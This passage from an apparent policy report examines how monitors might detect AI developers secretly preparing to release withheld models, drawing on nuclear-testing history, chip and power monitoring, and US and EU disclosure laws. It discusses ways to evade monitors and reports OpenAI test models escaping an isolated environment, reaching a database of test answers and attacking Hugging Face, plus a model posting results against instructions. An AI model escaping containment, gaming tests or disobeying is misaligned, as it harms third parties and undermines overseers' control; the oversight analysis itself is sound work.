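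Unusual activity at Pokhran was hard to pick out from years of ordinary work, because much of what happened there before the tests had also happened earlier in the decade. American agencies watched the site regularly but not constantly, and one analyst was regularly assigned to it. For the review, ten analysts spent about five days on everything available and pieced together signs that something might be going on. The ten had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for, but a monitor with more people would still have had a better chance.

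India also hid its work better than in 1995. The day after the first tests, the CIA (1998) acknowledged that India had gone to some lengths to conceal its activities and intentions. The American protest had shown India which signs the satellites could detect, and India took care to avoid them. Jeremiah judged this to be "about equal" parts American failure and Indian success.

The 1995 protest delayed the tests by more than two years, and it was probably worth making despite this drawback. Jeremiah thought so too. But to stop a preparation, any monitor may have to reveal that it knows about it, and the other party can then work out how it knew. Jeremiah advised monitors to expect this, to start looking for new indicators immediately, and to avoid revealing everything they know. An AI regulator that confronts a developer about reserved servers should similarly assume that the next preparation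 will not involve servers reserved in the same way.

Detecting preparations doesn't always enable a monitor to stop them. Pakistan tested on 28 May 1998, 17 days after India. Kenneth Bacon, a Pentagon spokesman (1998), said that the United States had monitored Pakistan's preparations very closely and that Pakistan had not deceived anyone. President Clinton spoke to Pakistan's prime minister about five times in the two weeks before the tests but could not dissuade him. Jeremiah's personal opinion was that better intelligence would not have prevented India's 1998 tests either. Warning had stopped India in 1995, when its government was less determined. How useful a warning is therefore depends on how much pressure the monitor can apply and how badly the other side wants to proceed.

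### Readiness that a state declares

A state can also announce that it is ready. Kennedy at first doubted that this would work. In a March 1962 address, he rejected another moratorium without inspections, even one in which the United States stayed ready to test. He said that good scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never happen, and that staff at large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. His administration had explored the idea and found it impossible to carry out.

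Ten months later, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) suspended tests during talks with the Soviet Union and Britain and declared that the United States was keeping the ability to resume at any time. This can be reconciled with his earlier statement because in 1962 he had been considering an indefinite wait, whereas by January 1963 the United States had an active test programme, with people and equipment in place, and was postponing tests for the length of some talks. Readiness is easy to maintain for a while after work stops, but becomes harder to maintain as people leave and equipment ages.

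The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. As a condition of accepting it, the United States adopted a policy called Safeguard C, which committed it to staying ready to test in the banned environments. Ogle wrote his history for the people who might have to resume such tests. In a 1985 foreword, John Foster, who had led the Livermore weapons laboratory and had urged Kennedy to resume testing, warned that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would require. The country had therefore largely lost the readiness it had declared, even though it still tested underground every year.

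Since the United States stopped underground testing in 1992, published American estimates of the time needed for a fully instrumented underground test have mostly ranged from about eighteen months to three years. A simpler test would take less time. In September 1961, the laboratories had planned to hold their first test ten days after the order. The later estimates are longer partly because the 1961 test did not have to produce much information, but three decades without a test must also account for some of the difference.

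A state can overstate or understate its readiness, so other states should compare its declaration with what they see at the site. If it overstates its readiness, others will expect less warning than they would have, which may make them nervous but will not leave them unprepared. Understating readiness creates the same false confidence as secret preparation. The monitor of an AI developer should therefore check a declaration of long readiness times more carefully than one of short times.

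### Comparing the cases

The last row of the table, on the American return to atmospheric testing, shows how long a capable state took to resume testing when it had dismantled its preparations and then worked openly.

| Case | Held back | Prepared early | Appearance from outside | What monitors knew | From decision to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests, 1961 | Nuclear tests | Test sites for a long series | Restraint and continuing talks | Possible motives; four days' notice from a public airspace warning | About 5 weeks |
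| Japanese carriers | Carriers beyond the treaty limit | Liners and depot ships with suitable hulls | Merchant ships and naval auxiliaries | Some conversions, with details still uncertain in 1943 | Unclear; some liners joined the fleet 6 to 12 months into the war |
| Soviet biological plants | Mass production | Factories, staff and methods | Civilian microbiology | Suspicions after 1979; much more from a defector in 1989 | Full production never began |
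| Indian tests, 1998 | Further nuclear tests | A test site and devices | Familiar activity at a known site; official assurances | The site and the manifesto, but not the decision | About 32 days |
| American atmospheric tests, 1962 | Nuclear tests | Very little | Public orders | The president's announcements | Nearly 6 months |

The two secret test programmes each took about a month, while the openly conducted American one took nearly six months. This difference is roughly what one would expect if early preparation saved several months, but it is not a reliable measure of what secrecy saves, because the tests themselves were different. India set off a few underground explosions at a site it had used before, whereas the United States had to set up a large operation in the Pacific.

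The table also includes only cases that came to light. The Soviet Union and India revealed their preparations by setting off nuclear explosions, Japan's ships went to war, and a defector described the biological programme. A state that prepared a weapon, never used it and kept its staff quiet would not appear. Monitors have therefore probably missed more preparation than the known cases suggest. The missing cases could also make preparation look more dangerous than it is, because preparations that a government quietly abandons are the least likely to become known. India in 1995 and Stepnogorsk both show that a state can prepare for years and still not act.

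The other reservation is that a trained model needs nothing like a shipyard or a nuclear test site. A ship has to spend months in a yard, where people can see it, and it can't carry troops while workers turn it into a carrier. The United States knew where India's nuclear test site was. An AI developer can copy a model, keep one copy in ordinary internal use and prepare another for different users. Losing or deleting one copy doesn't remove the capability, whereas the Asama Maru was gone once a torpedo sank it.

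A nuclear test also doesn't put a weapon into service. American intelligence thought in September 1961 that new designs from the Soviet tests were very unlikely to affect Soviet military strength within the next few months. Other states that missed the preparation still had time to respond after the first explosion, as the United States did. People can use a released model on the first day, so a monitor that misses the preparation for its release may not have that time. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to its users in a day when only permission was missing. A developer with a finished model could therefore take much less than the month or so that the Soviet Union and India needed.

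## What an outside monitor can see

American intelligence missed India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests even though it knew where to look. An AI developer preparing to release a withheld model may change nothing outside its buildings, and a monitor may not know which data centre to watch. Most proposals for checking AI agreements aim to detect large training runs or hidden data centres. A developer with a finished model doesn't need either one, so the monitor has to judge each source of information by which steps towards release it could reveal.

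| Channel | What it measures | Access it needs | Exists today? | Steps it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Size and electricity use of data centres | None from the developer, though grid data may need a government's help | Yes | Serving capacity, if the developer builds more |
| Chip counts and registries | Who has AI chips, and where | Sales records and inspections, or special hardware | Only in part | Serving capacity |
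| Records and measurements inside data centres | What the chips are doing | Entry to the site and instruments the operator can't alter | Mostly as research | Final training; perhaps large-scale tests and serving |
| Public services | What customers can use | A customer's account | Yes | Rollout |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, purposes and work in progress | Staff who can talk safely | Yes, unevenly | Any step |
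| Intelligence | Messages, purchases, human sources | A state's agencies | Yes, for some states | Any step, but unreliably |
| Evaluators inside companies | Models, safeguards and internal practice | The developer's consent or a legal power | Just beginning | Tests, safeguards and perhaps approval |

### Buildings, power and chips

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and construction work, and grid records show how much electricity it draws. This is enough to find the largest sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that data centres big enough for frontier training are impossible to hide because of their physical size and power consumption.

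Smaller sites are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and over 80% of data centre electricity went to non-AI work.

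Serving a withheld model to a few dozen users might take far less. If it took 64 chips, an assumed figure, they would draw about 77 kilowatts at the same rate, less than a tenth of one percent of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. Nobody could pick out a load that small from a satellite image or an electricity bill. A capability that depends on thousands of agents working together would need many more chips.

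A public launch is easier to detect if the developer has to build new facilities for it, since construction takes months. But satellite images won't show when a developer switches existing servers from research to serving customers.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so a registry could record each new chip's movement from the factory to its data centre. Operators would report their chips, inspectors would count a sample, and cameras would show whether any were removed. Chips already in use would be harder to track, because there were millions of them in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record.

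Monitors could also verify a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this was at least two years away. Rahman wrote in May 2026 that current hardware still lacked this capability and that it could never be added to many older chips.

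A monitor with even a perfect registry would know only where the chips are. It could use that to calculate the maximum number of people a developer could serve next week, which is helpful for public release because servers can be the last thing the developer needs. This maximum is useless for release to a few users, since any large developer has enough chips to serve them.

### Measurements inside data centres

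A monitor with access to the inside of a data centre, or at least to its power cable, can learn something about what the chips are doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects this rhythm with a power meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Operators that tried to hide it could sometimes avoid detection, but the most effective ways of doing so required much more computing to train an equally good model.

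These results come from simulated power data, because measurements from real facilities of this size are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the work on real hardware. They also point out that the meter detects a regular cycle, not training itself. Bulk testing of a finished model may produce a similar cycle, so the meter might raise an alarm during pre-release capability tests. The monitor couldn't learn from the alarm which model the developer was testing or why.

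The more serious limitation for detecting a release is that the method distinguishes training from inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and treats inference as harmless. Serving a newly released model is inference, so even a meter that worked perfectly would show nothing unusual while a developer put a withheld model into use.

A monitor could perhaps also use the same meter to look for a cluster that switches from training to serving. But developers stop training for other reasons, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause, and they also serve models heavily for their own use. A switch would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence of an approaching launch.

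AI chips also record their own power and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers using these readings to detect training in two situations. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can collect the readings. If the developer runs its own hardware, the monitor needs tamper-resistant chips, because otherwise the developer could switch off the readings or falsify them. A developer that rents chips is therefore easier to monitor than one that owns its data centres.

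The most thorough proposal is to account for everything the chips do. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the operator logs its work. To check the log, the monitor repeats a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

This argument is much stronger for training than for release. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the monitor can account for 99% of their time, leaving the equivalent of 1,000 chips unaccounted for. A training run that needed the whole data centre for 30 days would take 3,000 days on those 1,000 chips, or more than eight years. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make prohibited training take over a hundred times as long, so this would nearly meet their standard. But 1,000 chips are more than fifteen times the 64 assumed above for a small group of users.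 To rule out that use, the monitor would have to account for about 99.94% of all chip time.

If a log recorded which version of a model each job used, a monitor could still see a developer repeatedly retesting a model it claimed to have shelved, which is one of the more informative signs of preparation. An agreement that only limited training would have little need for this detail, so its drafters would have to require it deliberately.

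Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assume conditions that make verification difficult, such as rapid progress in algorithms and militaries using AI for secret work. One workable plan would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and have states build a shared data centre that all of them had checked.

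Harack and colleagues' conclusion covers the use of models as well as their training, so in principle a scheme like this could detect a release. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, which they expect to remain hard to verify even after those five years. This matters if a withheld capability is intended for an army. The scheme also depends on the inspected state's cooperation. They think that methods a state can use alone, such as satellites and spying, can show another state's activities in broad outline, but don't reliably show what its computers are doing.

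### Why finding training differs from finding a release

The most detailed recent work on covert AI development is about training. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty under which states would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman, also at MIRI, examined whether a developer could avoid this by dividing a large training run among many small sites connected over the internet.

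Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and concluded that spreading out a training run is feasible. The hardware to exceed the proposed treaty's training limit this way would cost less than $2 million, while exceeding the much higher threshold in California's SB 53 would cost about $3.8 billion. Spreading out the larger runs wastes a lot of computing, but a determined developer could afford it.

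Several assumptions favour the developer: it has up to two years, it never runs out of good training data, and all of its sites finish each round of work together. Rahman argues that relaxing these assumptions would not change the main result, and that even six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. The simulator's estimates are less certain because they extrapolate from experiments with fairly small models, and at most 16 copies training together, to models as much as 300 times larger. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at the top of the range.

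Rahman recommends a chip registry, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on the memory as well as the computing power of unregistered clusters. The memory limit would raise the cost of one large secret run by about 50% and require roughly five times as many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the work, concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. The full paper is more cautious. It rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against states, and accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state. This caution seems right, since a state can punish whistleblowers and control who enters its buildings.

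All of these countermeasures work better because the operation is so large. Secret training on this scale needs a great many chips, hundreds or thousands of sites, technicians to maintain them and months of work. Each site gives the monitor another chance to detect the operation, and finding one may expose the others.

Preparing a finished model for release has almost none of these features. The developer has already done the large training run, quite possibly in the open and without breaking any rule. The remaining work can happen in a known data centre with its existing staff. Any training that remains is probably fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are the hardest kinds to find because, as Rahman notes, they are easier to spread out than pre-training. Even with a complete chip registry and honest inspections, a monitor might miss the preparation.

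*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Training a dangerous model must require a large, monitored cluster, and models small enough to escape the limit must be harmless. Even if both conditions hold, a developer could release a dangerous model that it trained before the limit took effect or with permission. Training limits keep developers from creating new capabilities and were never meant to control existing ones.

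*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most monitoring proposals assume training takes place in large, identifiable data centres. It warns that training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. If they do, monitors would lose their best way of finding new models before they are finished. Their ability to detect a release would hardly change, because it never depended much on finding clusters.

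Some proposed controls on AI chips would still allow the inference that a release requires. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips, so that each group can answer text requests but can't usefully join a larger training run. They also consider chips that can do only inference. Both measures address the dangers of training, but the danger of a withheld capability comes from running a model that already exists, which Scher and Thiergart recognise is much harder to govern.

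Another of Scher and Thiergart's ideas addresses the problem more directly. They write that to monitor how people use a model, a monitor must know about every running copy and make sure that each has the required oversight. The most promising way to do this is to keep the weights in a few closely watched data centres, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from removing them. They thought this might take one to five years to develop.

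With such a system in place, a monitor would notice if a developer moved a model to a government's own machines. If the developer instead gave new people access to a copy that stayed where it was, the monitor would notice only if it could also see the list of people who can send requests.

### Customers, staff and spies

Anyone can monitor a public AI service. Outside evaluators can repeat earlier tests through a customer account and check whether the model behaves like the one they examined before release. Researchers can also use AI systems' effects on the economy to estimate what the systems can do, which may reveal a capability that the developer didn't announce. However, a monitor that first learns of a model when it launches gets no advance warning.

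A public service also reveals little about models that only the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart expect powerful systems to have visible effects in most fields, but name AI development and cyber operations as important exceptions. A developer or government would most want a withheld model for those same uses.

Scher and Thiergart considered secret internal models harder to monitor than released ones, and suggested monitoring them through spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors. They thought interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology, could be ready within a year. They also recommended offering asylum to people who report violations, and creating ways to report that would work even under intense state surveillance.

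Rahman expects whistleblowers to be effective against scattered training partly because it needs so many workers. Preparing a finished model for release, by contrast, might take only a dozen people, but the monitor already knows where they work. An inspector with access to the developer's staff can ask who can use each unreleased model, what the reserved servers are for and which approvals are pending, without waiting for someone to come forward. Engineers may not know the purpose of their own work, so it would help to ask several teams separately and compare their answers.

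States can also use their intelligence agencies, which *The Closing Window* mentions as a fallback if other ways of finding scattered training fail. Rahman expects financial investigators to do well against private companies, because buying millions or billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware is hard to conceal. But preparing a finished model for release may involve no unusual purchases. That leaves informants and intercepted messages, which can reveal a decision that no satellite would show. Regulators and rival companies don't have these sources, and even a state can't count on them, as the United States found in 1998.

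Evaluators working inside a company may be best placed to notice covert preparation, because they see the models and safeguards and can talk to the people who build them. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are an early trial of this arrangement. The terms the evaluators signed determine what they can tell a regulator.

Evaluators also have to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often change a model between outside tests and release. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights, and almost any change to the weights produces a different code. If the hardware is secure enough that the operator can't fake the result, matching codes show that the tested model and the released one are the same. In 2024, Nvidia's version of this protection worked on only one chip at a time, while the largest models need many.

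Even with a perfect match, the evaluators wouldn't know whether the developer had another model it hadn't shown them. To find out, they would need to see the developer's records and talk to staff outside the team hosting them.

### How outsiders have learned of unreleased models

Several unreleased models became public knowledge in 2026, and the ways in which this happened give some idea of which channels work.

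| What outsiders learned | How they learned it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had a model called Mythos | Leaked company files | At most 42 days after general internal use began |
| An OpenAI model had posted test results online against instructions | OpenAI disclosed it | At least 10 weeks after the incident |
| OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face | The victim reported an attack; OpenAI later found its own models responsible | 5 days for the attack; at least 9 for the models' role |
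| Unreleased models could solve very hard mathematical problems | Developers and their staff presented the results | Unknown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones | More than two dozen people talked to a reporter | Unknown |

The Mythos files leaked before Anthropic announced the model, so outsiders learned of it during the 42 days between the start of general internal use and the announcement. Outside monitors cannot count on such leaks.

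Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, learned of OpenAI's test models because the models broke into its systems. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Transformer reports that they escaped from an isolated environment and reached a database that contained the test's answers. One was an unreleased model that OpenAI described as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

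Nine days is quick compared with the other cases, but the attack had a victim with its own reasons to investigate and speak out. Preparation for a release harms nobody outside the company, so no outsider would be likely to raise the alarm. OpenAI also had full access to its own records and still took a week after the attack ended to recognise what its models had done, so a monitor with less access should expect to be slower.

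The model that posted its test results online had made headlines in May for its mathematics, a success OpenAI publicised about two months before it disclosed the misbehaviour. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but a monitor that relied on voluntary announcements would probably learn of a model's achievements well before its faults.

Mathematical results have since become a common way to learn of unreleased models. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped to solve hundreds of other problems. A proof is unusually good evidence of capability because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. However, it shows only that the model had the capability by the time it found the proof, and the developer chose when to publish.

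A published proof also reveals little about how soon the model could be released. A company might produce one with a single enormous and expensive run, on a model that has no safeguards and often fails at simpler work. The proof puts the mathematical capability at level 2 of the readiness scale but doesn't show whether it has reached the remaining levels.

The sources for Mills' report of 24 November described debates inside the companies, including one over whether to train new models at all. No proof could have revealed these debates, which bear directly on what a developer may do next. People who fear the models may be more willing to talk than colleagues who don't, so the report could exaggerate how widespread these worries are. The report also doesn't include the dates when the companies finished the models, so a reader can't work out how long the secret lasted.

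These discoveries came from people, lost files, a victim and the developers themselves, not from satellites, power meters or counts of chips. This is partly because few of the proposed instruments are in use, but it is also what one would expect given how little computing a finished model needs. Most of the discoveries showed that a model existed or what it could do, but gave little idea of how close it was to release. The delays are measured from an incident or the start of internal use, so they are only a rough guide to how long it would take to notice preparation. The table doesn't include models that have stayed secret.

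### What inspection costs the inspected party

A developer or state may refuse inspection even if it has nothing to hide. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, in which a state believes that revealing enough to prove its compliance would make it less secure. They consider this trade-off the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

An inspector who can read a developer's code can learn how to build a similar model, and anyone who has enough access to copy the weights can take the model itself. If the data centre also serves an army, the inspector may learn about military work unrelated to the agreement. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing.

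The monitor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train the model to answer them, which makes the results worthless. Scher and Thiergart suggested testing models on protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, or jointly building an AI evaluator that would examine a model and report only its conclusions. They doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a capable state, and the AI evaluator would have to be competent and hard to trick.

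Rivals have accepted some of this risk in arms control. During the 2010s, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites as often as 18 times a year. But the risk is greater with AI, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, while an inspector who counts missiles doesn't learn how to build one.

The measurements that reveal the fewest secrets are also the least useful for detecting a release. An operator might accept a power meter because it gives the monitor only a single changing number, but the monitor can learn almost nothing from that number about who is about to use which model. An hour's interview with the person in charge of a launch could establish whether a release is being prepared, but it could also expose much of the company's strategy.

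A monitor checking for release mainly needs to know which unreleased models exist, who has access to them, what the developer has reserved servers for and which approvals are complete. It doesn't need the weights, the training code or the research methods, which are the most dangerous secrets. Rivals would value the information the monitor sees, but they couldn't use it to build the model. Checking for release could therefore put fewer technical secrets at risk than checking for training, although the developer would have to disclose more about its plans.

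Those plans can still be dangerous if they leak. A list of unfinished safeguards would help an attacker choose a target, and a rival state that learned it was six months behind might hurry. A monitor that collected such lists from every major developer would be an obvious target for spies, so it would need to be as secure as the companies it inspected.

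## What developers must disclose about withheld models

Most monitors can't inspect a developer, so they depend on what it must report or has promised to report. A reporting rule helps them if it shows, before release, that the developer has less work left than outsiders believe. Legislators wrote the current rules mainly to reveal risks and accidents, so the rules reveal readiness only incidentally.

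| Rule | Event that triggers it | Who receives the information | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release to any third party | The public | The day of release | $1 million per violation |
| | Internal use | A state office, in confidence | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Same |
| | Critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days | Same |
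| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Release; internal use; incidents | As in California | Release: same day. Internal use: every three months, or a schedule the state accepts. Incidents: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Each year | The developer; then the state and the public, with redactions | 30 days after the developer receives the report | $1 million, then $3 million |
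| EU AI Act | Training passes a threshold, or the developer learns that it will | European Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Release on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | Before release | None for the voluntary code itself |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training of a shelved base model counts towards it. The duties most relevant here apply only to large developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

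When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer can publish all this on the day of release, so the report need not give any advance warning.

Under the Act, a developer deploys a model whenever it gives a third party access for use, so a release to selected partners counts as deployment. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer could therefore describe a favoured customer's early access as evaluation, and an official who disagreed would have to show that the access had a different main purpose.

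A developer might also avoid the report when it releases a model without safeguards. It must issue a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and its own published safety framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. Suppose it has already released a model with classifiers, then gives a few users the same weights without them. Since classifiers are separate programs, the developer could argue that it hasn't modified the model. It might still be violating its framework, but outsiders would have no new report to alert them.

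The provision on internal use comes closest to what a monitor needs. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

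The office could learn of a powerful unreleased model from a good summary, and an official who compared successive summaries might see the safeguards improve. But reserving servers or signing up customers doesn't change the risk from internal use, so a developer could leave both out of an honest and complete summary. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments removed these assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

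The reports are also too infrequent. Suppose a developer files a summary on 1 March and decides the next day to release the model in the earlier example. Even if it has prepared nothing, it can release the model 77 days later, on 18 May, two weeks before the next summary is due on 1 June. A developer that has prepared in advance can release it much sooner.

California has even less right to information about a release to the federal government. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a contract that required secrecy might override the duty to publish a report. This matters because giving a model to a few officials is one of the quickest kinds of release.

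The rules on incidents set stricter deadlines, but they don't apply to most preparation. An event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves injury, death or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, and getting a model ready for customers involves none of these.

SB 53 may be more useful against a developer that lies, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announces that it is withholding a model until the safeguards are ready, while it prepares to release the model without them, the announcement could be misleading even if the preparation is lawful. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says nothing about its plans also seems to run no risk under this provision.

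A large developer can also be penalised for violating its own framework, so the promises it makes there have some legal force. Only the Attorney General can sue. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so publicity and the cost of litigation would probably worry it more.

The Act's whistleblower protections don't cover many of the employees who would know about a covert release. They cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A small secret team could easily include no such staff. An engineer who reserves servers, or a salesperson who signs up users, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act preserves their right to report violations under that law, but lawful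 preparation isn't a violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that lawmakers took up the following month (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and duties, so it has the same weakness that developers can release the report on a new model at the same time as the model.

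New York's law is somewhat stronger than California's on internal use. A developer in New York needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule. New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, while California's provision on sharing information mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. However, New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

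New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer can be fined $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but the law doesn't require it to list any models. The office may ask for more information in the statement and may consider further reporting requirements through regulations, so it could probably request a list of unreleased models without a new law.

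Illinois has gone further by requiring large AI developers to undergo outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's law the first in the United States to do so. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the enacted version dropped them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 2030 start date was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

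Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has followed its framework, published the required reports and sent the state its summaries on internal use.

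If a framework requires certain tests before staff use a model extensively, an auditor may ask for the test records, which would show that the model exists and roughly how finished it is. The developer must provide whatever the auditor reasonably needs, although it can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Contracts with future users and plans for server capacity have little to do with compliance, so an auditor would have no obvious right to see them.

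The audit is also annual. If auditors looked at a developer's current work for a few days each year, a 70-day preparation would be under way during their visit only about one time in five (70 ÷ 365 ≈ 19%). They would then have to write their report, and the developer would have 30 days after receiving it to publish a redacted copy. Even the state gets a redacted version. An audit is therefore better suited to finding that a developer's account of itself was wrong last year than to warning of a release next month. Audits still have some deterrent value, because a developer planning to mislead the state would have to expect an auditor to read its records later.

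### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the earliest trigger of any of these laws. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission publishes a list of such models and can add ones that nobody has reported.

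The earlier warning-time example also assumed a two-week delay for the monitor, but counted it from the decision to release. Here the two weeks start when the developer foresees how large the training run will be, so a regulator could know about a model months before anyone decides to release it. But the notification wouldn't show how much work remained, and the developer wouldn't have to notify the regulator again each time it finished a step.

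The duty may well not apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach it. A company whose staff use an unreleased model to write code for its next model could reasonably call this research and development. A company whose staff use such a model to run the business would have a weaker case. The wording of Article 52 supports early notification, but a developer with a reason for secrecy could rely on the exclusion.

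The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Before placing a model on the market, signatories must give the AI Office a report on its systemic risks and how they have reduced them, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This is better than a report on the day of release, but a company could meet the requirement by reporting the evening before. The code also sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but these have little to do with preparing a release.

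Signatories also adopt a general safety framework. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* says this framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market, and include planned measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes duties that last throughout a model's life but focus on assessments before it reaches the market. A framework need not describe the state of any particular model, even if it applies to every model under development.

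The Commission's power to ask questions may matter more than the scheduled reports. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement by the AI Office starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones; the powers over new models began in August. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Officials could request documents to find out which approvals are complete and who already has access, but they would first need a reason to ask, and the Act would have to cover the model.

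Rules that take effect when a model is released may also encourage developers to keep models internal. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Act as measures that might widen the gap between internal and public models. The effect of the two American laws is probably small, because developers can publish the required report on the day of release and both laws also impose some requirements on internal use. The EU's requirements are heavier. The essay also raises concerns about proposals to make developers liable for substantial harm. Because internal use rarely harms outsiders directly, such liability might delay public release without affecting internal use.

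### What the companies have promised

Voluntary commitments can provide for disclosure earlier than the laws do, and in more detail. In June 2026, Anthropic promised US government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials who tested such a model before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff, would learn a lot about how finished the safeguards were. But the promise informs only one government and sets no minimum period of access before release. Because it refers only to "broad release", Anthropic could also give a model to its own staff or a few partners first.

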